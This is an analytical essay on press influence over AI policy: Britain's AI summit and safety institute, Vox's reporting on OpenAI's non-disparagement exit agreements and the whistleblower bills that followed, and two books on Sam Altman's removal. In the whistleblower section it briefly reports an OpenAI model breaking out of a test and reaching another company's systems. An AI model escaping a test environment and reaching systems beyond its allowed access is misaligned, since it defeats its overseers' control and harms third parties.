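The New European's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is really talking about the dangers of AI* suggested a more personal motive, that Sunak expected to lose office and was preparing for his next job. His later work for two AI companies makes this look perceptive, but it is weak evidence of his motives in 2023, because a prime minister who sincerely cared about AI would have been just as employable afterwards.

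### From the taskforce to Bletchley Park

The government announced its first funding in April, before most of the coverage appeared. It committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models within about two weeks of Hogarth's essay. Ministers rarely find that much money so quickly because of an article. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay had also been out for only a few weeks, while ChatGPT had been out for five months.

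The taskforce's purpose then seems to have narrowed. According to the official account of the May meeting, it was to help improve public services as well as work on safety. When the government appointed Hogarth to lead it on 18 June, Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth will head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) described it only as a body to look at safety risks. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth said that Sunak wanted to "supercharge the field of AI safety".

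Hogarth's essay is the newspaper article most likely to have changed British policy. It was prominent and came first, and two months later Hogarth was running the relevant part of government. But he was already a well-known investor who had long written about AI, and officials could have picked him for that. No minister seems to have said publicly that the essay led to his appointment.

ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak had announced the summit earlier in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement. The statement and its coverage probably helped him win over other governments, even if he had made up his mind beforehand. He also announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reported that his staff were still trying to work out what this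 meant. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a system learns in training and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and the government settled for testing through a chat window, with a promise that the companies would not log what the testers typed.

The best evidence of influence on policy is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously". He then announced the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body to test new models. He therefore gave a public warning as a reason for acting, but that warning came directly from the statement's signatories, and he did not cite The Times, TIME or the Financial Times.

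City A.M.'s *No10* reported that Sunak told people not to lose sleep over extinction, and that a government paper for the summit judged an existential threat "highly unlikely" but found too little evidence to rule it out. Sunak still opposed quick legislation. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

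All 28 countries at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Clifford described the other results to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on the science, and there would be two more summits. Nine developers had also agreed with a group of Western and allied governments to let their next models be tested before release. Clifford explained the summit's timing mostly by the rise in spending on AI models. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, he said, and companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024, without knowing beforehand what those models could do.

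The commitments were vague. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that Sunak gave few details of the promised access, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called both agreements "relatively thin on detail", though it judged the summit a very good idea. Still, Britain ended the year with a funded institute and some access to unreleased models, which was a change in policy. The press contributed modestly to this change by making the subject respectable and giving Sunak an anxious public to reassure. The company chiefs, his advisers and his own ambitions explain most of the rest.

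### Whether extinction talk served the companies

The company chiefs may have done more than the newspapers to persuade Sunak, and Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they stood to gain a great deal. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. In his account, tobacco companies decided in 1953 to fight regulation by asking for ever more research into whether cigarettes were harmful, and AI companies found a better strategy. They talked about future catastrophe, which made present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and they presented themselves as the only people able to control what they had built.

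Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. He wrote that as late as 2021, the Commission's documents on AI risk never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Kayser-Bril observed that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 had paused. He doubted there was a secret plan and thought it more likely that the companies had noticed how well the story worked.

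Some of this fits Britain well. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and ruled out early regulation in the same speech, and he relied on voluntary promises from companies that had signed it. Officials feared antagonising those companies because the testers needed their cooperation. But the extinction warnings can hardly have dissuaded Sunak from regulating, since his government had already chosen the light approach in the March white paper. They did lead to a public body to check the companies' work. The European example has a similar weakness. Von der Leyen gave her speech before she tried to weaken the AI Act, but that doesn't show that the speech led to the attempt, and the EU adopted the act in 2024 anyway.

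The argument also works better against some of the people giving the warnings than others. Altman and Hogarth had money or careers in AI, but Yudkowsky wanted to stop the companies' main business, and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. David Krueger, an AI researcher, replied to the laughter at the White House in *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment for New Scientist. He wrote that it was unfortunately not crazy to worry that everyone might die. He pointed out that Alan Turing had expected machines "to take control". Turing was writing decades before there was an AI industry to protect.

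The organisers of the statement did not ask anyone to ignore present harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said regulators could also deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI. Even if Hendrycks was sincere, Véliz's worry about distraction is reasonable because politicians have limited time, and researchers have since tested it by experiment. A company can also believe its own warning and profit from it. The profit is a good reason to distrust the company's proposals for regulation, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's point about having only one attempt.

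### The policies in 2026

The institute survived the change of government in 2024. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three unreleased advanced systems. Its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart. It often kept its results private, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the tests could find dangers but could not show that a model was safe.

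In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Anthropic had agreed at the same time to help with public services, which made it a partner of the government while the institute was testing its models. Keir Starmer's Labour government put more money into the institute, according to The Spectator. Before the election Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) found that Starmer had largely kept to Sunak's hands-off approach.

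The summits continued in South Korea, France and India, with less emphasis on safety. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration at the Paris summit in early 2025. Testing before release has lasted better than the summits' emphasis on safety. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model in 2026 as too dangerous for general release, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week it published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

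## Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements

British ministers heard about extinction risk largely from the heads of AI companies, some of whose employees were less free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing pay they had already earned. She worked from contracts and emails that former employees gave her. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it was ending the practice. Members of Congress cited her reporting in two letters to the company that summer.

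### How the agreements worked

Technology start-ups pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. The equity usually vests in instalments, so employees must work for a certain time before each part becomes theirs to keep. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise, even accurately. It is broader than a confidentiality agreement because it covers opinions and public facts as well as secrets.

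Suppose a start-up grants an engineer 4,000 units of equity, of which 1,000 vest each year. She leaves after three years, so she gives up the last 1,000 units and keeps 3,000, worth $1.5 million at $500 each. Many companies would offer her extra pay to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and she could turn it down and remain free to criticize the company. Under OpenAI's terms, she gets nothing extra for signing and may lose the $1.5 million if she refuses. If she signs and years later tells a podcast that the company tests its models too hastily, she may still lose the equity, even if she is right and reveals no secrets.

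### The documents and Altman's denial

In the week of Piper's first article, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, and both leaders of its superalignment team resigned. The team worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned."

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered a reason why former staff said so little. She had seen the exit agreement, which barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the company's governance division, had refused to sign and said publicly that he had given up a large sum by refusing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put his equity at nearly $2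 million.

OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman conceded on Twitter that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

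On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second article, which was based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the equity. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".

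Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Gizmodo wrote that the papers suggested he did know about it. Piper wrote more cautiously that they complicated his claim, and OpenAI did not directly answer when she asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. Stronger evidence came in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on a brief that former employees had filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a disinterested witness either.

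The leaked emails also showed how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". When another former employee hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances for a private company's staff to sell equity for cash. The engineer in the example would still own $1.5 million on paper but might never be able to spend it, so OpenAI could punish a critic while truthfully saying that it had taken nothing back.

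### Why OpenAI reversed itself

On the day of the second article, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones unless the clause was mutual. Piper called this "a huge step forward" but pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to let everyone sell their equity.

If Kwon was right about the dates, OpenAI had started looking at the clause before Piper published anything. But it did not tell former employees that they could speak until after her first article and her questions for the second. Her sources described a "firestorm" inside the company after the first article. Current employees were probably the readers who mattered most. They held the same kind of equity and would face the same papers when they left, and OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, depended on keeping them. No regulator had ordered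 a change, and Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, also attribute the retreat to media coverage.

This effect is clearer than any that followed Metz's interview with Hinton or the British front pages, though it was a change to one company's policy, not to the law.

### Reporting without the company's help

OpenAI could have dismissed an anonymous quotation as the complaint of a bitter former employee. It could not do that with its own contracts, and Vox put key documents online for readers to check. Nor could the company put pressure on Piper by withholding interviews. She had interviewed two of its founders in 2019, but this story did not depend on their cooperation. Each official reply in fact gave her another claim to compare with the papers, which is how Altman's apology led to an article about his signature. (Two books on OpenAI published the following year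 retell the episode.)

Leaked documents are a biased sample, because the people who leak them choose which ones to hand over. Piper's sources had money at stake and wanted OpenAI to give up its power over their equity. She partly addressed this problem by consulting four experts in employment and labour law, one of whom called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". The documents established what OpenAI had threatened, but not that it had ever carried out the threat.

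Piper also knew the people involved. She wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and had long belonged to that movement. Kokotajlo had explained his resignation on LessWrong, the forum whose users had been wary of Metz. A reporter who followed such discussions was more likely to notice that former staff were oddly quiet, and people in AI safety had reason to expect her to understand their worries.

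The same closeness could create a conflict of interest. Piper counted herself among "those of us who care deeply" about AI going well, and a reporter who shares her sources' fears may question them less. Her first article said the resignations "almost certainly" meant that OpenAI had become less interested in safety. Leike had said something similar, but the exit agreement was poor evidence for it, since a company can want silence for many reasons, including embarrassment. Philanthropic grants to Future Perfect raise a separate question about independence. Readers could still check the main finding for themselves by reading the contracts.

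### The employees' letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Right to Warn. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that concerned the signatories.

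The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and for a culture in which staff could criticise openly. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed, and neither to forbid criticism about risk nor to punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit", as Piper had described. The text does not mention Vox, and the signatories would have known about the agreements already because OpenAI had presented them with the documents. Piper's reporting may have helped in another way, since OpenAI had released former employees from their promises less than two weeks earlier and those who had signed the agreements could criticise it at less risk.

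Kevin Roose covered the letter the same day in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*. Piper had written mostly about contracts, while Roose treated them as part of a wider "culture of recklessness and secrecy". Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, told him that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, observed that most OpenAI employees nevertheless seemed content.

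Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies to obstruct people who report violations to it. In a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chairman, they said OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. They asked for enforcement even if OpenAI was reforming "in light of public disclosures of their illegal contracts" (quoted in Warren and Trahan, 2024). Those disclosures must include Piper's, though the phrase does not name her.

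The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and the complaint's visible effects were in Congress. Protected whistleblowers gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, whose office shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post was the first to report on the letter.

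### Three letters from Congress

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. In the letter, published by Schatz's office (2024), they asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and cited Piper's second article in a footnote to that question. They next asked whether OpenAI would also give up the power to exclude people from tender offers, which Piper had said the company still needed to settle. This is a full trace because it connects specific questions to a specific article.

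Piper's articles were among several prompts for the senators' letter. Its first footnote lists five other news stories, four of them from The New York Times and The Washington Post. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) linked the letter to a Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its newest model. Most of the letter's 12 questions concern testing, security and promises to the White House, and the senators could have asked those without Piper's reporting.

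Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, citing the employees' open letter, the SEC complaint and two Post articles, but not Vox. He mentioned that he had been objecting to restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees back in May" (Press Herald, 2024).

A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, named Piper in a footnote and used her description of a ban lasting "for the rest of their lives". They cited Roose far more often, in at least eight footnotes. They also stated one of Piper's findings more strongly than she had, writing that employees would lose their equity for criticising OpenAI, when she had written only that they could. They asked for copies of the messages in which OpenAI claimed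 to have released its former staff. Both had already introduced or supported whistleblower bills for other fields.

All three letters demanded information but could not compel a change. OpenAI had announced its new policy two months before the first letter, so at most the letters made it harder for the company to abandon that policy.

### The federal bill and California's law

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with Grassley as lead sponsor (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for this protection with an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing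 law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government.

An employee whose company retaliated could win her job back, along with double back pay and damages. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, employees could not sign these rights away in a contract. That would directly address the exit agreements OpenAI had used.

The bill came a year after Piper's articles, and the documents behind it mostly cite other sources. Senator Grassley's office gave his letter to Altman as background, and that letter relies on the SEC complaint and the Post. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, traces Grassley's interest in whistleblowers to his work on a fraud law in 1986. The link to Vox is Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill after leading the letter that cited Piper. Piper's reporting probably helped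 turn an old cause of Grassley's into a bill about AI, by making the agreements public and making it easier for employees to complain about them. But he might well have written one anyway after the SEC complaint reached his office.

In August 2026, the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. In June, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, had offered nearly the same text, with the protection extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

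California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report grave dangers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law protects a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also reduced the number of people who qualify. The law would do little for an engineer who thought her employer was cutting corners on tests but could not point to a possible catastrophe.

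Any influence Piper had on SB 53 is more speculative than her influence on the letters. The law grew out of a broader safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before her first article. Its protections may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) reported on a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, which could affect SB 53. One of the federal bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, had cited Piper's reporting to Altman in 2024.

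## Two books on OpenAI, one written with access and one without

Piper had contracts and emails that readers could check for themselves. Reporters who want to know how OpenAI's leaders treat each other mostly have to ask people, and the company can refuse to help. Two books about OpenAI, both published on 20 May 2025, cover many of the same events and so provide a rough natural experiment on how access affects reporting. For *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal interviewed the chief executive, Sam Altman, along with his family and colleagues. OpenAI declined to cooperate with Karen Hao on *Empire of AI*.

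Both reporters concluded that Altman had repeatedly misled people he worked with. They differed on how far to excuse him, and Hao also used the story to argue against the whole industry.

### Hao's three days at OpenAI

Hao visited OpenAI in 2019 to write a profile for MIT Technology Review. She told Carole Cadwalladr, in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026), that the company was "just serious enough for a profile" but not important enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter, so she got the assignment.

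OpenAI presented itself as a transparent non-profit, but during her three days there it controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. In her first meeting she asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief technology officer and chief scientist, why they wanted to spend billions of dollars on this problem when the money could do good elsewhere. She had meant it as an easy question, but she recalled that Brockman paused for about 12 seconds.

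Hao's profile came out in 2020, after nearly three dozen interviews. She wrote that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's commitment to openness and collaboration, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation.

Hao thought she had been quite nice to OpenAI in the article, but by her account the company then stopped giving her interviews. She later learned that Altman had emailed staff to say that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should keep working and prove her wrong, since a public fight would only draw attention to it. This is close to a textbook case of a company withdrawing access after criticism, though the account is Hao's alone. She kept reporting on OpenAI. Her mentors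 told her she would always find another way in, and she learned early to rely on people who talked without the company's permission.

### The terms for each book

Hagey's book grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin wrote for the Journal in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. She did more than 200 interviews.

OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate with Hao too. In Mashable's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), Hao recalled warning the company to expect a critical book and promising it every chance to answer. During almost six months of talks, she hesitated to approach employees on her own and began to wonder whether OpenAI was offering interviews to limit the number of people she contacted. Eventually she ran short of time and emailed staff directly. She thinks this annoyed the company, which had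 other authors to choose from, so it dropped her. If her suspicion was right, OpenAI limited her reporting during the talks merely by promising interviews.

Hao interviewed more than 250 people. An extract in The Atlantic drew on over 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. People who say she wrote without access mean that she wrote without the company's permission.

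Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books, those by Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two were trying. He did not name Hao. She said the post made journalists keener to see what she had written, so if he hoped to discredit her, it had the opposite effect. It may not have helped Hagey much either, since readers have reason to be wary of a biography that its subject recommends.

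### The removal of Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman on a video call on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Employees revolted, and Microsoft, the company's most important investor, offered him a job. Within a week he was running OpenAI again, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

The board was silent about its reasons, so people guessed. Some suspected a plot by effective altruists, others a crime or a bid for power by Sutskever. Hao and Charlie Warzel published an early account in The Atlantic. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought it strongly supported another theory, that people who wanted to sell products quickly had fallen out with people who wanted to move cautiously towards AGI. In May 2024 one of the directors, Helen Toner, explained the firing publicly.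 She complained, among other things, that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

Hagey gave much more detail. Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her extract in the Journal. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. In the summer of 2023 a director heard by chance that the OpenAI Startup Fund was apparently not paying the investors it was meant to pay. After months of evasion, the board discovered that Altman owned the fund himself, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*. Soon afterwards Sutskever called Toner. He would not say what was troubling him but suggested she talk to Mira Murati, by then chief technology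 officer.

Murati told Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them or destroy their credibility. Sutskever thought Altman was dishonest and dreaded how Altman would react to learning of their conversations with directors. So two of Altman's own executives had set the firing in motion, not the outside directors, as most people had assumed. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey also described a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board.

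The directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They were counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive. Instead she led the revolt against them, according to a passage from Hagey's book that manton (2025) quoted.

Shakeel Hashim reviewed both books in Transformer's *Book Review* and found that Hao corroborated "virtually everything" in Hagey's account and often added to it. Hao reported, for example, that Sutskever told three directors he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for AGI. The directors had also found that Altman was not open with them about a breach of the company's safety procedures for releasing models. Hao wrote that he seemed to have kept lying to them even while they were confronting him about lying.

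Hagey and Hao interviewed many of the same people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Sworn testimony is a better check. Lawyers questioned Murati under oath in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI*, Hayden Field used her deposition and the trial exhibits to reconstruct the same weekend. Ronan Farrow published new documents about Altman in The New Yorker in 2026. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he praised both Hagey and Hao but thought the public still had no definitive account of the alleged evidence when he began his reporting.

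The two reporters differ more in their explanations than in their facts. Hao told Big Think that the firing resulted from an ideological rift. In Hagey's account, the directors acted mainly because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. A legislator could draw quite different lessons from these explanations. A stronger board or another chief executive might be enough if the problem was Altman's honesty. But if the problem was a conflict between speed and safety, the failed firing suggests that a company's own board cannot restrain it and that the government would have to. The misreported safety approvals fit both explanations.

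Either way, the explanation came 16 months after the firing, when Hagey's extract appeared. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* asked whether it would have mattered if people had known at the time. It might well have, because employees rallied to Altman, with Murati among their leaders, without knowing that she had supplied much of the case against him. But their equity in the company also gave them a reason to want him back.

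### Where access made a difference

Altman talked to Hagey about his childhood in St Louis, where he remembered thinking that computers would one day learn to think. His relatives and friends were also sources for her. At Loopt, a location-sharing start-up that Altman ran in his twenties, senior colleagues twice asked the board to replace him. Both reporters cover those complaints. Hagey added that Altman responded to worries about privacy by raising them himself. He went to Washington to suggest that lawmakers could regulate the industry early, with Loopt helping to decide the rules. Hashim found the similarity to OpenAI's lobbying striking. A senator who had heard Altman propose licences for AI in May 2023 would have good reason to read that chapter, which a biographer grateful for his cooperation would be unlikely to emphasise.

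Access may still have affected how Hagey judged Altman. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called her book "the authorised version", though also "no hagiography", and observed that she explained away some of his behaviour as a dislike of conflict. Hashim thought she was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially on the exit agreements that Piper had exposed. Hao treated that episode as another example of Altman lying. But a fair reporter lets the accused reply, and Hagey had Altman's replies because he had talked to her, so some of her apparent leniency may just be fair reporting.

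Hashim nevertheless preferred Hagey's book. He found it sharper and better at connecting Altman's youth to his conduct at OpenAI, and thought polemics and a lack of focus undermined Hao's "meticulous reporting". Others liked what he objected to. The Economist thought OpenAI's refusal to cooperate gave Hao's account "more bite". Reformed Journal's *The rules don’t apply. We’re not a typical company* accepted her argument about the industry almost entirely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2025) liked *The Optimist* much less than Hashim did, and wondered whether Hao's might be the better book. Hao won the National Book Critics Circle award for nonfiction, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* put her book among the year's best. Much of the disagreement was about her argument rather than her reporting, which even Hashim called exemplary.

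### AI companies as empires

In 2020 and 2021, Hao worked on articles about "AI colonialism", which described communities, mostly in poorer countries, that were harmed by AI and saw few of its benefits. She planned a book about the AI industry as a modern empire, then decided to tell the story through OpenAI because it had done the most to accelerate spending on AI.

Hao argues that AI companies, like empires, seize resources, including land, energy, water and data gathered from the internet. She argues that they also rely on cheap labour. She interviewed Kenyan workers who suffered psychological trauma from labelling toxic material for OpenAI's filters, and described Venezuelans who took poorly paid labelling work after their country's economy collapsed. She sees another parallel in control over knowledge. In an interview with Drilled, she recalled that companies used to attract AI researchers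 by letting them publish. OpenAI then promoted the idea that publishing could help "bad actors", and its competitors became more secretive too. Most AI researchers already worked for large technology companies, so those companies came to decide what outsiders could learn about the field.

European colonists also used Christianity to justify what they took, and TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* describes AGI as playing the same role. Hao told Drilled that Altman changes his description of AGI to suit his listeners. She said he tells Congress that it will cure cancer and solve climate change, chief executives that it will be a worker they can buy as a service, and consumers that it will be a friend.

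Hao puts the fear of extinction in the same category. When she began the book, she assumed that people talked about AI killing everyone because it made their products sound powerful, which is roughly Kayser-Bril's argument. Her interviews persuaded her that many of them meant it. Some had voices "quivering with that fear". At a company retreat, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful. But Hao took this as evidence of "quasi-religious movements", as she put it in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*. In her view, people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both make ever larger systems seem necessary, and speculation about the future excuses pollution and exploitation happening now.

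But a fear can be sincere, contagious and convenient for a company and still be correct. Hao noticed that people's language changed as they spent years in a small, closed community. That may explain how some of them came to believe in the danger, but it does not rebut the reasons Hinton and Yudkowsky gave for believing in it. Hashim complained that Hao dismissed catastrophe "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep".

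He also had a good reply to her point that nobody can define intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI by its effects, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such systems would transform the economy whether or not psychologists agreed on what intelligence is. Hao told Mashable in May 2025 that the technology's track record was "still middling", but AI models have since improved so much that this is no longer a good reason to set the question aside.

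Hashim found Hao's comparisons with slavery distasteful, and The Economist thought she went too far in likening AI laboratories to colonial empires. Hao also cited *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions tend to make life worse for people without power. Hashim answered that technology has, over time, improved life expectancy, child mortality and living standards for everyone. Both could be right, since "over time" can mean several generations. Hashim's stronger complaint was that Hao favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but says almost nothing about the harm they do.

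Hao defends the metaphor by arguing that it explains how to resist. Empires need the things they take, so people can weaken them by withholding those things. She cites Cerrillos, on the outskirts of Santiago, where residents held up a Google data centre for five years to protect their public water supply. Her book overstated one Chilean data centre's water use a thousandfold, an error she later acknowledged. In 2026 she told Cadwalladr that popular resistance had also forced OpenAI to close Sora, its video generator, because protests had delayed data centres, the backlash had made investors nervous, and too few people used the product. This is a very broad use of "resistance", since companies often close expensive products that few people want.

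Hao is more persuasive about power. Cadwalladr asked her whether things would be better if Altman were more upright. Hao answered that character matters when someone has so much power, but that replacing a bad person with a good one would still leave a handful of people making decisions for billions who have no formal way to hold them to account. Her answer is a serious challenge to any book built around one man's character, and to Hashim's conclusion that Altman should not be the person developing AGI. It changes the question from who should run OpenAI to what any such company should be allowed to do.

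### Why two books cannot isolate the effect of access

OpenAI had read Hao's 2020 profile of the company, and she had told it that she would be critical again. It may have talked to Hagey because she was already likelier to be kind. If so, the difference in access doesn't explain why Hagey's tone is milder and Hao's is angry.

Hagey and Hao also wanted to write different books. Hagey was writing a biography, which needs scenes from the subject's life. Hao was making a case against an industry, and she would presumably have made it even if Altman had given her 50 hours. Her interviews in Kenya and South America did not depend on OpenAI's decision. She was also not entirely without access, because the company had once let her in for three days, and that visit made her more suspicious.

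A proper test of how access affects reporting would need many books, or at least one reporter working both with and without it. These two can still rule out some sweeping claims. Hagey had access and Hao did not, yet both published much the same evidence that Altman deceived his board, probably because people who knew about the firing were willing to talk to both of them. Hao would have been at a much greater disadvantage on a subject that only the company could explain, such as the tests of an unreleased model.

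### Mallaby's interviews with Demis Hassabis

Sebastian Mallaby (2026) had far more help with *The Infinity Machine* from his subject, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mallaby used to write for The Economist and The Washington Post and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said at a launch event there (*CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*) that he had spent about 35 hours with Hassabis and talked to a hundred other people over nearly four years. He did not interview Altman. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* noted that the conversations with Hassabis seemed mostly to take place in a cosy north London pub.

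Mallaby also let Hassabis read the manuscript. His rule, which he first used with Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, is that the subject may comment but that he is "not promising to change a comma", and a long argument follows. Hassabis therefore saw more than the subject of a magazine article learns from a fact-checker, but he had no right of approval. The arrangement can work if the author is stubborn, though readers can't know which sentences changed. Mallaby did keep a whole chapter that Hassabis disliked, about Hassabis's attempts to get DeepMind out of Google.

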